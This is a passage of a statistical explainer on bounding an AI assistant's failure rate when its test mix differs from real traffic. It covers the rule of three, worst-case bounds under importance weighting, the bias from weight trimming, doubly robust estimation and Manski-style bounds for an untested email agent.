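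A test without failures can still show that the failure rate is probably not high. If $N$ random requests from traffic all pass, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate $r$ at which this would happen 5% of the time. Solving $(1-r)^N = 0.05$ gives $r \approx 3/N$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. In medicine, this is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against reading zero events as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The lower limit is always zero when a test has no failures, so the company should report a one-sided upper bound. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a sample of a language model's replies contained no harmful ones, which gave an uninformative lower limit of zero.

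If 100,000 random requests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.0 failures per 100,000. The company's tests were not a random sample of traffic, so this bound is too low for them. The Korn–Graubard interval doesn't correct this. With no failures, its formula for the effective sample size becomes zero divided by zero, and the version Bayer and colleagues describe then uses the raw number of tests, which leaves out the weights.

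### How the least-tested context sets the bound

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) solved this problem for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. Engineers test these systems on thousands of simulated incidents and expect no failures. At the Sizewell B power station in England, for example, they ran the computer-based protection system through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. The mix of incidents in the tests may differ from the mix the reactor will face.

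Their derivation uses the failure rates $r_i$ of the separate contexts. The chance that every test passes is

$$\prod_i (1-r_i)^{n_i} \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\sum_i n_i r_i\Big) .$$

To get a bound with confidence $1-\alpha$, they keep every combination of failure rates for which this chance is at least $\alpha$, and look for the one with the highest overall rate. If the true combination isn't among those they kept, then a clean test had a probability of less than $\alpha$, so the bound is wrong in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of repetitions. By the inequality, every combination they keep satisfies

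$$\sum_i n_i r_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} .$$

The right-hand side works like a budget of expected failures, equal to about 3 for 95% confidence. The task is to spend it so that the overall rate, $\sum_i p_i r_i$, is as high as possible. Write $d_i = p_i r_i$ for what context $i$ contributes to that rate. The budget then becomes

$$\sum_i d_i\,\frac{n_i}{p_i} \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le d_i \le p_i ,$$

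where the limit $d_i \le p_i$ holds because a context can't fail more than 100% of the time. Each unit of contribution from context $i$ uses up $n_i/p_i$ of the budget. The worst case therefore puts as much as possible into the context with the smallest $n_i/p_i$, which has the fewest tests relative to its traffic. If that context reaches its limit of $p_i$ before the budget runs out, the rest goes to the context with the next smallest ratio, and so on.

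Usually the budget runs out in the first context. At 95% confidence, this happens whenever that context has at least three tests, and the bound simplifies to

$$R \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{w_{\max}}{N}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} .$$

This is the rule of three multiplied by the largest importance weight.

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate this with 3,000 tests, split into five classes of 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. If the mix of classes in use matches the mix in the tests, the 95% bound is about 0.001. They then raise the share of the six-test class from 0.2% to 10.2% of use and lower the share of the largest class from 50% to 40%. The bound rises 40-fold, to 0.040, even though all 3,000 tests passed. The simple formula gives 0.051 because its exponential approximation is inaccurate for a class with only six tests. For the company's 1,000 medical tests, the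 approximation error is below 0.2%.

### From 3 to 845 per 100,000

The table applies the method to the company's tests, assuming that all 100,000 passed. The last column shows the most each context could contribute if it received the whole budget.

| Context | Tests | Share of traffic | $n_i/p_i$ | Largest contribution, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | 0 | 0.8% | 0 | 800 |
| Medical advice | 1,000 | 15% | 6,667 | 44.9 |
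| General chat | 20,000 | 60% | 33,333 | 9.0 |
| Coding help | 29,000 | 23.2% | 125,000 | 2.4 |
| Hostile requests | 50,000 | 1% | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

Over the tested contexts alone, the worst case is that all the failures occur in medical advice, so the 50,000 hostile tests don't lower the bound. The assistant could fail on 0.3% of medical requests and still have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 medical tests. Since medical advice makes up 15% of traffic, the bound is 44.9 failures per 100,000 requests, fifteen times the 3.0 that the company could claim if its tests had matched its traffic.

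The email agent comes first in the filling order because it has no tests. Its failures use none of the budget, so in the worst case it fails every time, which adds its entire traffic share of 800 per 100,000. The full budget remains for medical advice, so the bound for all traffic is 800 + 44.9, or about 845 per 100,000. The company could lower this bound by testing the email agent, even briefly.

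The gamma interval leads to the same figure for the tested contexts. With no failures, $\hat R$ and $\hat V$ are both zero, and the upper distribution consists only of the imaginary failure, with a mean of $k$ and a variance of $k^2$. Its shape is therefore 1 and its scale is $k$. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1 is an exponential distribution, whose 95th percentile is

$$k \ln 20 = \frac{w_{\max}}{N}\ln 20 = \frac{15}{100{,}000}\times 3.0 = 44.9 \text{ per } 100{,}000 .$$

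(A two-sided interval would use the 97.5th percentile, which is 55.3.) The agreement shows that large weights and missing support are two degrees of the same problem. As the number of tests in a context falls, $p_i/n_i$ grows, and so does the bound. When the context has no tests, the ratio is infinite and only the limit $d_i \le p_i$ keeps the bound finite. The gamma formula has no such limit, so the company has to add the email agent's 800 separately.

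Applying the rule of three to Kish's effective sample size can give a bound that is too low. Bishop and Povyakalo discuss an earlier formula by Ehrenberger that does nearly the same thing, with a bound of $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_i p_i^2/n_i$. For the company's tested contexts, it gives 12.7 per 100,000. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 in 1,000 medical requests and never in the other tested contexts. Its true failure rate across the tested contexts is then 15 per 100,000, but it would still pass every test 37% of the time, and each time the company would announce a bound below the true rate. A 95% bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time. Bishop and Povyakalo also found that Ehrenberger's formula gave far too low a bound in their five-class example.

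### What the bound assumes

The derivation multiplies the probabilities of passing each test, so the tests must be independent. Nuclear engineers can come close to independence by resetting the protection system after every simulated incident. Language model tests are often not independent because testers run the same prompt several times or write many variations of it. Suppose the company's 1,000 medical tests were 100 prompts, each run ten times, and the assistant either always or never failed on a given prompt. The company would then have only 100 independent medical tests, and the bound for the tested contexts would be 449 per 100,000.

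The traffic shares also have to be right. If medical advice made up 17% of traffic instead of 15%, the bound would rise from 44.9 to 50.9. An error of that size is plausible when the company estimates its shares from 1,000 labeled requests. The gamma interval also treats the weights as known, and Bayer and colleagues say that handling estimated weights needs further work.

The third requirement is a grader that misses no failures. This is relatively easy to meet in a reactor safety test, where each simulated incident should shut down the reactor, but much harder when the grader has to judge whether medical advice is dangerous. If the grader catches a fraction $s$ of failures, a test reveals a failure with probability $s\,r_i$ instead of $r_i$, and the bound for the tested contexts must be divided by $s$. For a grader that catches 80% of failures, the bound would be 56 per 100,000.

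The company would have to measure $s$ on replies it already knows are failures, and this measurement is uncertain too. In the coronavirus survey, the laboratory test had detected all 56 confirmed infections it was tried on. A grader with the same record could still miss about 5% of failures, at 95% confidence. Bayer and colleagues extend both the gamma and the Korn–Graubard intervals to account for this uncertainty and for false alarms. The company can remove false alarms by reading the replies its grader flagged, but it would have to read a sample of the replies that passed to find missed failures.

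## Trimming large weights and the bias it causes

The company's interval is wide, from about 5 to 93 per 100,000, largely because a single medical failure has a weight of 15. A common remedy is trimming, which lowers every weight above a chosen cap to that cap. (In medical statistics, "trimming" often means excluding cases, and Liu and colleagues call capping "truncation".) Trimming makes the weighted rate vary less from one test to the next but also makes it too low on average, so the system looks safer than it is.

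### How a cap lowers the rate

With a cap of $c$, the trimmed rate is

$$\hat R_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min(w_i, c)\, f_i .$$

On average, context $i$ produces $n_i r_i$ failures. Substituting this for $f_i$ and subtracting the true rate in the tested contexts, $R$, gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_c] - R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,w_i>c} (w_i - c)\, n_i r_i .$$

Trimming a context's weight lowers the expected rate by the weight removed times the context's expected number of failures, divided by $N$. This reduction is never negative, so trimming alone never raises the expected rate.

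In the running example, a cap of 5 lowers only the weight on medical advice. The medical failure counts as 5 instead of 15, so the weighted rate falls from 26 to 16 per 100,000. The squared weights of the failed cases add up to 46.2 instead of 246.2, so the standard error falls from 15.7 to 6.8. If the observed failure rates are the true ones, the bias is $-(15-5)\times 1$, or −10 per 100,000.

Trimming removes 10 units of weight from each of the 1,000 medical tests. The 10,000 lost units represent 10% of all traffic, or two-thirds of medical requests. The trimmed rate is biased because it is calculated as if those requests never failed. The untrimmed rate makes the same assumption about the email agent's requests, but they are only 0.8% of traffic.

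### Closer on average but with worse intervals

The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance, measures how far an estimate typically is from the truth. It is 15.7 per 100,000 for the untrimmed rate, which has no bias, and $\sqrt{10^2 + 6.8^2}$, or 12.1, for the trimmed rate, so the trimmed rate is typically closer to the truth.

All of this improvement comes from repetitions in which the untrimmed rate is too high. The true rate is 26. With failures in the other contexts unchanged, two medical failures would give an untrimmed rate of 41 and a trimmed rate of 21. With one medical failure, trimming lowers the estimate from 26, which is exactly correct, to 16. With none, which happens 37% of the time, both rates are 11, so trimming does not reduce the most dangerous error, which is missing the medical failures altogether.

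A normal interval around the trimmed rate runs from 2.7 to 29.3. It contains 26, but over many repetitions its coverage would be only about 57%, compared with 70% without trimming. Its width depends on the standard error of 6.8, which doesn't include the bias. Trimming reduces the gamma interval's coverage less, from 99% to about 93%, but lowers its upper limit from 93 to 40.

More testing makes this worse if the cap stays the same. With ten times as many tests in the same mix, the standard error would be 5.0 untrimmed and 2.2 trimmed, but the trimmed rate would still have a bias of −10. Its interval would almost always miss the true rate, and its typical error would be twice that of the untrimmed rate.

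Whether trimming helps depends on how many failures the trimmed context should produce. Suppose only one context is above the cap, with weight $w$ and $m$ expected failures. Trimming lowers the variance by $m(w^2-c^2)/N^2$ and adds a squared bias of $m^2(w-c)^2/N^2$. It reduces the mean squared error if

$$m < \frac{w+c}{w-c} .$$

With a weight of 15, a cap of 5 reduces the typical error only if the expected number of medical failures is below two, which corresponds to a rate of 200 per 100,000. The company can't tell from its single failure whether the rate is 20 or 300 per 100,000. The cap that minimizes the typical error would be about 3 at the lower rate and 11 at the higher one. At the higher rate, a cap of 5 would increase the typical error from 26 to 32.

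### Giving the trimmed weight to other cases

Survey statisticians usually restore the total weight after trimming. *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias*, by Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke, describes this as a common extra step. In the running example, trimming reduces the sum of the weights from 99,200 to 89,200. Multiplying all the weights by 99,200/89,200 restores the sum and raises the trimmed rate from 16 to 17.8 per 100,000.

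Rescaling replaces the assumption that the trimmed 10% of traffic never fails with the assumption that it fails as often as the rest. Let $e$ be the trimmed share of traffic, $r$ the failure rate in the trimmed context and $\bar r$ the average failure rate over the weight that remains. The bias is then

$$e\,(\bar r - r) .$$

In the example, $e$ is 10%, $\bar r$ is 17.9 per 100,000 and $r$ is 100, which gives a bias of −8.2. If the assistant never failed on medical requests, $\bar r$ would be 12.3 and the bias would be +1.2. Rescaling can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, but the estimate is still too low when the trimmed context has an unusually high failure rate.

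The result also depends on which tests receive the trimmed weight. R Documentation's *Trim sampling weights* describes a function in a standard survey package that divides the trimmed amount among the untrimmed observations. If each of the 99,000 untrimmed tests received an equal share, its weight would rise by 0.10. Each hostile failure would then count six times as much as before, and the 50 hostile failures would help raise the rate to 21.8. This is closer to 26, but only because hostile prompts would carry weight taken from medical ones.

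### Rules for choosing the cap

Many surveys set the cap from the weights alone. The table applies several such rules to the company's tests, without redistributing the trimmed weight.

| Rule for the cap | Cap | Weighted rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times the median weight | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| The same, multiplied by a factor that grows with the spread of the weights | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 99th percentile of the weights | 3.1 | 14.1 |
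| 4 times the average weight | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Median plus 5 times the interquartile range | 4.3 | 15.3 |
| Square root of 10 times the average squared weight | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Square root of $N$ times the average weight | 314 | 26 |

The rules' results differ by almost a factor of three, and some are extremely sensitive to the test mix. The company has exactly 50,000 hostile tests, so the median falls halfway between their weight of 0.02 and the coding weight of 0.8. Swapping one coding test for a hostile one would lower the median to 0.02, the first cap to 0.07, and the weighted rate to 1.6 per 100,000. The 99th percentile is equally sensitive because medical advice makes up exactly 1% of the tests. With one more medical test, the percentile would be about 15 and the rule would trim nothing.

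Even so, *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* calls it common practice to set the largest 1% of weights to the 99th percentile. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, tested percentile caps on simulated treatment studies, with 1,000 datasets of 500 people for each of three scenarios. When they estimated the weights with a logistic regression that was too simple for the data, trimming helped a lot. In the most complex scenario, a cap at the 87th percentile cut the average error from 30.3% of the true effect to 6.5%, and a cap at the 92nd raised confidence interval coverage from 64% to 100%. When the regression had the right form, trimming made little difference. Trimming never reduced bias when the weights came from boosted decision trees, and trimming beyond the best level increased bias for every method.

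Lee and colleagues conclude that the main problem was wrong weights, and that analysts should improve the model that produces the weights before capping them. This counts against trimming in the running example, because the medical weight comes from counting requests rather than from a doubtful model.

Survey statisticians make a similar distinction. In the US national school assessment, NCES, the government's education statistics center, traces very large weights to causes such as underestimated enrollment and high nonresponse. These weights are partly accidental. When a survey deliberately samples some groups more heavily than others, Van de Kerckhove and colleagues don't treat the resulting large weights as outliers, and they trim separately within each group. If the company did the same, it would trim within each context, but the weights within a context are all equal, so no cap would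 change anything.

Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, compared four trimming rules on data for which they could calculate the true answers. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 US census tracts and estimated five quantities, such as household income and the number of older residents. The bias from trimming was consistently below 1%. Trimming reduced the mean squared error for the three quantities only weakly correlated with the weights, but could increase it for those more strongly correlated. These quantities are very different from rare failures, though, because removing a little weight from a few of 1,000 incomes barely changes the average, whereas the company's cap removes two-thirds of the weight of its most important failure.

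The same caution applies to the international survey of adult skills that Van de Kerckhove and colleagues worked on. In 11 countries, trimming shifted average numeracy scores of around 250 by less than 0.1 points and changed the standard errors by less than 5%, so it neither helped nor hurt much.

*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) gives the theory behind the last rule in the table. The cap grows with the square root of the number of test cases, so it trims less as data accumulates. The cap guarantees a finite variance, and under weak conditions the estimate approaches the true value. But it is very loose for rare failures. A single failure at the cap adds about $1/\sqrt N$ to the estimated rate, or 316 per 100,000 in the example. There, the rule would trim weights only if the company had fewer than 48 medical tests.

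Other work tries to choose the cap from the data. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) caps the product of each case's weight and its outcome, which for failure counts is the same as capping the weights of the failed cases. It offers guarantees for finite samples, whereas earlier proposals relied on cross-validation or large-sample arguments. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) proposes further caps for high-variance estimates. Liu and colleagues warn that methods whose trimming bias disappears in large samples work only for gaps in the data that arise by chance. Such methods can't repair a structural gap, such as the untested email agent.

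### Smoothing or flattening the weights

A cap gives all the largest weights the same value. Vehtari and colleagues developed Pareto smoothing to preserve some of the differences between them. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, as in their diagnostic, and replaces the $M$ largest weights, in order, by

$$F^{-1}\left(\frac{z-1/2}{M}\right), \qquad z = 1,\dots,M ,$$

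where $F^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding value of the fitted distribution. It then lowers any result that exceeds the largest original weight.

Vehtari and colleagues compared plain, capped and smoothed weights in simulations, using Ionides's cap. In an example where the weights had infinite variance, plain weights gave estimates with the least bias and the most scatter, while capped weights gave the most bias. Smoothed weights gave the smallest root mean squared error in almost all of their tests with normal and Student's t distributions. When the cap was based on the average weight, one enormous weight could raise the cap so far that other large weights were not trimmed.

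These simulations estimated averages of ordinary quantities. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, describes the bias from smoothing as often acceptable because it affects only the tail of the weights. When failures are rare, that tail may contain the one failure that determines the estimate. In the running example, smoothing has no effect because the largest weights are all 15.

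In *Post-stratified importance sampling*, Yao and Tikhonov (2026) found that when the weights had a very heavy tail, intervals from both plain and smoothed weights contained the true value far less often than claimed. They propose modeling the average outcome at each weight and the distribution of the weights, then combining the two, which gave nearly correct coverage in their heavy-tailed simulations. However, they developed this method for continuous distributions, and a table of contexts has only a handful of distinct weights. Smoothing failure rates across those weights would also let chat tests, with a weight of 3, influence the estimated medical failure rate, although failure rates need not change gradually with weight.

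Another method makes the weights more equal by raising each one to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 0 makes every weight 1, which gives the raw rate. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, point out that the best power depends on unknowns such as the size of the shift and the noise, so they average the predictions of regressions fitted with several powers. In their simulations, this often did better than rules that select a single power.

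Weighted regression has some protection against the bias from changing the weights. If the regression has the correct form, raising the weights to any power leads to the same coefficients in large samples. An overall failure rate lacks this protection because estimating it is like fitting a regression with only a constant, which has the correct form only if the AI fails equally often in every context.

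With a power of 1/2, the company's self-normalized rate is 26.4 per 100,000, with a standard error of only 7.1. The rate is almost the same as the unflattened 26.2, but only by coincidence. Flattening reduces the medical weight from 15 to 3.9 but raises the hostile weight from 0.02 to 0.14, so hostile failures now make up 37% of the estimate. If the medical reply had passed, the flattened rate would have been 21 per 100,000, compared with 11 unflattened.

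### Choosing a cap after seeing the failures

The company could report any rate from 8 to 26 per 100,000 from the same test results by choosing a cap between 1 and 15. Lee and colleagues warn that, without guidance on how much to trim, analysts could use trimming to get the result they want. The danger is greater for a safety claim because, without redistribution, every cap lowers the reported failure rate, which favors the developer.

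Choosing the cap with an automatic rule doesn't solve the problem if the rule uses the failures. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues describe trying several caps and keeping the one with the smallest estimated mean squared error. They note that the bias is hard to estimate, and in their evaluation they measure it as the difference between the trimmed and untrimmed results. For the company's data, this procedure would select a cap of 7.5. If the medical reply had passed, there would be no medical failure to count, so trimming the medical weight would seem to cause no bias. The procedure would then select a cap of 2 and give an estimate of 9 per 100,000, even further below the true rate than the untrimmed estimate of 11.

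The company should therefore choose the cap from the weights alone, before anyone grades the replies, and report the untrimmed rate as well. *Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children* shows how to report such results. It lists the odds ratio with the original weights (2.10), after trimming at the 1st and 99th percentiles (2.22) and with a cap of 30 (2.18), along with the effective sample size for each. Readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on the cap. From the company's figures of 26 and 16, readers could see that its conclusion does depend on the cap.

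### Comparing versions and claiming safety

Trimming is easier to defend when a company wants to compare two versions of a model. If the company tests each version separately and both have the failure rates in the table, trimming reduces the standard error of the difference from 22 to under 10 per 100,000. The bias cancels if both versions fail equally often on medical requests. If the new version halves every failure rate, the trimmed and untrimmed rates both halve.

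The bias doesn't cancel when the versions' failure rates differ in the trimmed context. Suppose the new version fails twice as often on medical requests. The true overall rate rises by 15 per 100,000, but the trimmed rate rises by only 5 on average. A company that mainly wants to know whether chat or coding has become less reliable can compare the versions in those contexts directly. This avoids the noise from medical requests without hiding a change in how often they fail.

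The cap also has to be the same for both versions. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues faced this problem across countries. A standard rule could trim many more cases in some countries than in others, and analysts comparing the published results would not have known that the possible bias differed.

Trimming is much harder to justify for a claim about the absolute failure rate. Suppose the company must show that its rate in the tested contexts is below 50 per 100,000. With the same 58 failures, the upper limit of the gamma interval is 93 without trimming and 40 with a cap of 5, so the company would meet the requirement only by trimming.

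The company could respond by adding a bound on the bias. The bias is the trimmed 10% of traffic multiplied by the medical failure rate. With one failure in 1,000 tests, that rate could be as high as about 470 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, so the bias could be as large as 47 per 100,000. This bound restores most of the uncertainty that trimming removed from the standard error.

### Predicting failures and weighting only the errors

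Instead of shrinking a large weight, the company can try to reduce what it multiplies. It trains a predictor that gives each reply $x$ a probability $m(x)$ of being a failure, perhaps using an automated judge. It has the assistant answer a sample of $M$ requests from traffic, averages the predictions for those replies, and uses the test cases to correct the predictor's errors:

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} m(x_k) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat w_j\,\big(Y_j - m(x_j)\big) .$$

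Here $Y_j$ is 1 if test case $j$ failed and 0 if it passed, and $\hat w_j$ is its estimated weight. If the predictor always gives zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted rate.

This estimate is called doubly robust because either the predictor or the weights can be wrong. Write $m_i$ for the average prediction in context $i$, and assume it is the same in tests and traffic. For the tested contexts, the bias is

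$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,(\hat w_i - w_i)(r_i - m_i) .$$

Each term in the formula multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the predictions, so the term is zero if either error is zero. Accurate predictions can therefore reduce the bias that trimming causes. With a cap of 5, the medical weight is 10 too low. If the average prediction for medical replies is 80 failures per 100,000 and the true rate is 100, the bias is −2 per 100,000, compared with −10 without predictions.

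The asthma study has a small example of this effect. Depending on the trimming, its odds ratios ranged from 2.10 to 2.22 with weights alone, but only from 2.03 to 2.06 in its double-adjusted models.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ratings of AI systems in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They wanted to estimate the average rating people would give in deployment, but their human ratings came from a different mix of raters and conversations, and some raters dropped out. They had a language model rate each reply while imitating a person with given characteristics, and used its rating as one input to a model that predicted the human rating. They fitted the predictor and the weights on one part of the data and applied them to another, rotating the parts so that every case was used.

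They estimated the weights in two ways. The classical version trains separate models for the difference in mix and for dropout, then divides one result by the other. The second version learns the weight directly. Ignoring dropout, it looks for the function $\beta$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tests}}[\beta^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{traffic}}[\beta] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tests}}\big[(\beta - w)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{tests}}[w^2] .$$

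The last term doesn't depend on $\beta$, so the true weight minimizes the left-hand side, which can be calculated without knowing that weight. The left-hand side, called the Riesz loss, is a squared-error loss of the kind that Hines and Miles found prone to overfitting large weights.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the methods on fully synthetic data and two partly synthetic datasets. One had 1,000 real conversations, with helpfulness ratings from GPT-5 used in place of human ratings. The other had 300 conversations that people had rated for harmfulness. The table gives the average coverage of the 95% intervals. RePPI is a recent method that also corrects a predictor's errors, but it assumes that the rated cases are representative.

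| Method | Synthetic data | Helpfulness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weights only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, classical weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, direct weights | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Doubly robust estimation with direct weights clearly did best, and also had the smallest average error on all three datasets. On the helpfulness data, its intervals were narrower than those from weights alone, at 1.7 points compared with 2.6. Its coverage on the harmfulness data still fell short of 95%, and the method relies on the equal-rates assumption, which here means that people with the same characteristics would rate the same content alike in both settings.

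All of these experiments estimated average ratings on a scale, where a rough prediction already explains much of the variation. Rare failures are harder, because even a predictor that gives the exact failure rate of every context may not identify which replies will fail. Such a predictor would give every medical reply a failure probability of 0.001. The failed reply would then have an error of 0.999, so its weight of 15 would multiply almost the same number as before, and the standard error of the correction would still be 15.7 per 100,000.

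The predictor has to give high probabilities to the replies that fail in order to reduce the standard error. If its probabilities are accurate on average but never exceed $q$, the variance of its errors in context $i$ is at least $(1-q)\,r_i$, compared with about $r_i$ without a predictor. A predictor whose probabilities never exceed 10% can therefore reduce the standard error by at most 5%.

Training the predictor on the company's own failures is difficult for the same reason. Guerdan and colleagues' procedure predicts each case with a model trained on other cases. When there is only one medical failure, the model that predicts it was trained without any medical failures and will probably give it a failure probability close to zero.

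An automated judge that recognizes failures could do better, but false alarms are a serious problem when failures are this rare. Suppose a judge catches every failure and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good replies. If the company counted each flag as a failure, the weighted false alarms in the tests would give the correction a standard error of 20.6 per 100,000, which is worse than with no judge.

Converting the flags into probabilities would help. At the failure rates in the table, half of the flagged medical replies would be real failures, so each medical flag should count as 0.5 of a failure. With a sample of 50,000 traffic requests, the total standard error would be about 12.2, almost the same as the trimmed rate's typical error but without the bias. The company would still have to estimate the 0.5, and its 1,000 medical tests would produce only about two flags.

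## What can be said about untested contexts

The company hasn't tested its email agent, so better weights and predictions can't supply a failure rate for it. The company can report the full range of overall failure rates that its test results allow, narrow that range with an assumption, limit its claim to the tested contexts, or predict the agent's failure rate from other information.

### Worst-case bounds

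The economist Charles Manski has developed bounds for missing data since 1989. In Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the simplest case splits a population into an observed and an unobserved part. For the company, write $r_u$ for the failure rate in the untested share $u$:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i:\,n_i>0} p_i r_i + u\,r_u, \qquad 0 \le r_u \le 1 .$$

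The company can estimate the sum, and the last term lies between 0 and $u$. If it estimates the sum at 26 per 100,000 and $u$ at 800 per 100,000, the overall rate lies between 26 and 826 per 100,000, ignoring sampling error.

Manski calls a gap like this an identification problem, meaning that it would persist even with unlimited data of the same kind.

To include sampling error, the company can add 0 to the lower end of its gamma interval of about 5 to 93 and 800 to the upper end, which gives about 5 to 893. This is slightly wider than necessary, because the true rate can't be near both ends of such a wide range. Each end can therefore allow a 5% chance of error instead of 2.5%, which narrows the interval to about 7 to 882. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses a method of this kind to estimate how well a different way of assigning reviewers to papers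 would have worked. For pairings that the original system could never have produced, it fills in the lowest possible score and then the highest.

The size of the gap is also an estimate. If the 0.8% comes from 1,000 labeled requests, its standard error is about 0.28 percentage points, or 280 per 100,000, far more than the standard error of 15.7 from the failures. The company can avoid the error in the 0.8% by counting the agent's requests in its logs.

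A gap of 0.8% would be tiny in most applications. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) studied data with a much larger gap. Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population for the coronavirus by April 6, 2020, so worst-case bounds on the infection rate were at least 99.5 percentage points wide. The company's bounds are only 0.8 percentage points wide, but the upper bound is 32 times the lower one because the failure rate is only 0.026%. If the assistant failed on 20% of requests in the tested contexts, the same gap would give a range of roughly 20% to 21%.

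Worst-case bounds therefore give little information about a rare failure unless the untested share of traffic is no larger than roughly the failure rate. For the upper bound to be at most double the lower one, the email agent could make up only 26 in 100,000 requests. The bounds can still show that the failure rate is below a much higher limit, such as 1,000 per 100,000 requests, which would hold even if the agent failed every time.

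### Bounds under a stated assumption

The company probably knows enough about its agent to rule out a failure rate of 100%. If it assumes that the agent fails at most ten times as often as the worst tested context, where the rate was 1 in 1,000, then the agent fails on at most 1% of its requests. This adds at most 8 failures per 100,000 total requests, so the overall rate lies between 26 and 34 per 100,000.

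The company can also calculate how bad the agent would have to be to cause as many failures as everything else together:

$$r_u = \frac{26 \text{ per } 100{,}000}{0.8\%} = 3.25\% .$$

This break-even rate is about one failure in every 31 email requests. It doesn't depend on any assumption about the agent, and the engineers can use it to ask whether the agent could fail that often.

| Assumption about the email agent | Highest overall rate, per 100,000 |
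|---|---|
| None | 826 |
| Fails on at most 10% of requests | 106 |
| Fails on at most 3.25% (break-even) | 52 |
| Fails on at most 1% (ten times the worst tested context) | 34 |
| Fails no more often than the worst tested context | 26.8 |
| Never fails | 26 |

The test results are the same in every row. Researchers who estimated coronavirus infections in Illinois saw the same effect. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) kept this assumption but replaced their assumption about the tests' accuracy, then tried stronger assumptions about who got tested.

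| Assumption about untested people in Illinois, April 6, 2020 | Highest infection rate |
|---|---|
| None | Over 99% |
| Infected no more often than tested people (Manski and Molinari) | 51.7% |
| The same, with a different assumption about test accuracy (Stoye) | 27.9% |
| Infection at least doubles the odds of being tested (Stoye) | 16.2% |
| Infection makes the odds at least five times higher (Stoye) | 8.9% |

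The upper end fell by more than a factor of ten without any new tests. Stoye considers the weaker assumptions in this list credible but calls the factor of five restrictive.

Manski and Molinari had a good reason for their basic assumption: clinics mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with a confirmed case, so the people they didn't test were probably healthier. The company can't make the same argument. Its testers sought out risky requests, but their reason for leaving out the email agent wasn't that it seemed safe. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can send replies may well fail more often than a chatbot.

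An assumption can also have unintended consequences. Manski and Molinari assumed that 60% to 90% of negative test results were correct. Stoye points out that, with this assumption, the upper bound could not have fallen below 40% even if every test had been negative.

The company's "ten times" assumption has the opposite problem. If all its tests had passed, the worst observed failure rate would be zero, and so would ten times that rate. The company would be assuming that an untested agent never fails because a chatbot had passed its tests. The multiple is also unstable when there are failures, because the medical rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from a single case. If the true rate were at its upper limit of about 4.7 in 1,000, the same assumption would allow the agent to add up to 38 failures instead of 8. It is safer to state the assumption as a fixed rate, such as 1% of email requests, and give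 the reasons for it.

### Assuming that failure rates change gradually

A different kind of assumption limits how quickly the failure rate can change between similar requests. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses this kind of assumption, with data collected under an old decision rule, to predict how well a new one would work. It uses importance weights to estimate the part of the result that the old data covers, then bounds the rest.

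Let $d(x,j)$ be the distance between an untested request $x$ and a tested request $j$, and let $L$ be the most that the failure rate can change per unit of distance. The rate at $x$ then satisfies

$$\max_j\,\big[r_j - L\,d(x,j)\big] \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; \min_j\,\big[r_j + L\,d(x,j)\big] ,$$

where $j$ runs over the tested requests. The rate must also lie between 0 and 1. Each tested request limits the rates around it, and the limits loosen with distance. Untested requests don't tighten the limits on one another, because a detour through a second untested request is never shorter than the direct route from a tested one. Khan and colleagues can therefore calculate the bounds directly instead of solving a large optimization problem. As $L$ grows, the bounds widen until they become Manski's worst-case bounds.

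They tried the method on visits to Yahoo's front page, estimating how often users would click on a featured article if Yahoo chose the articles differently. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits could involve a choice that the old rule never made. With $L$ set to 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and the improvement was greatest when the gap was smallest. A model that extrapolated from the old data overestimated the click rate.

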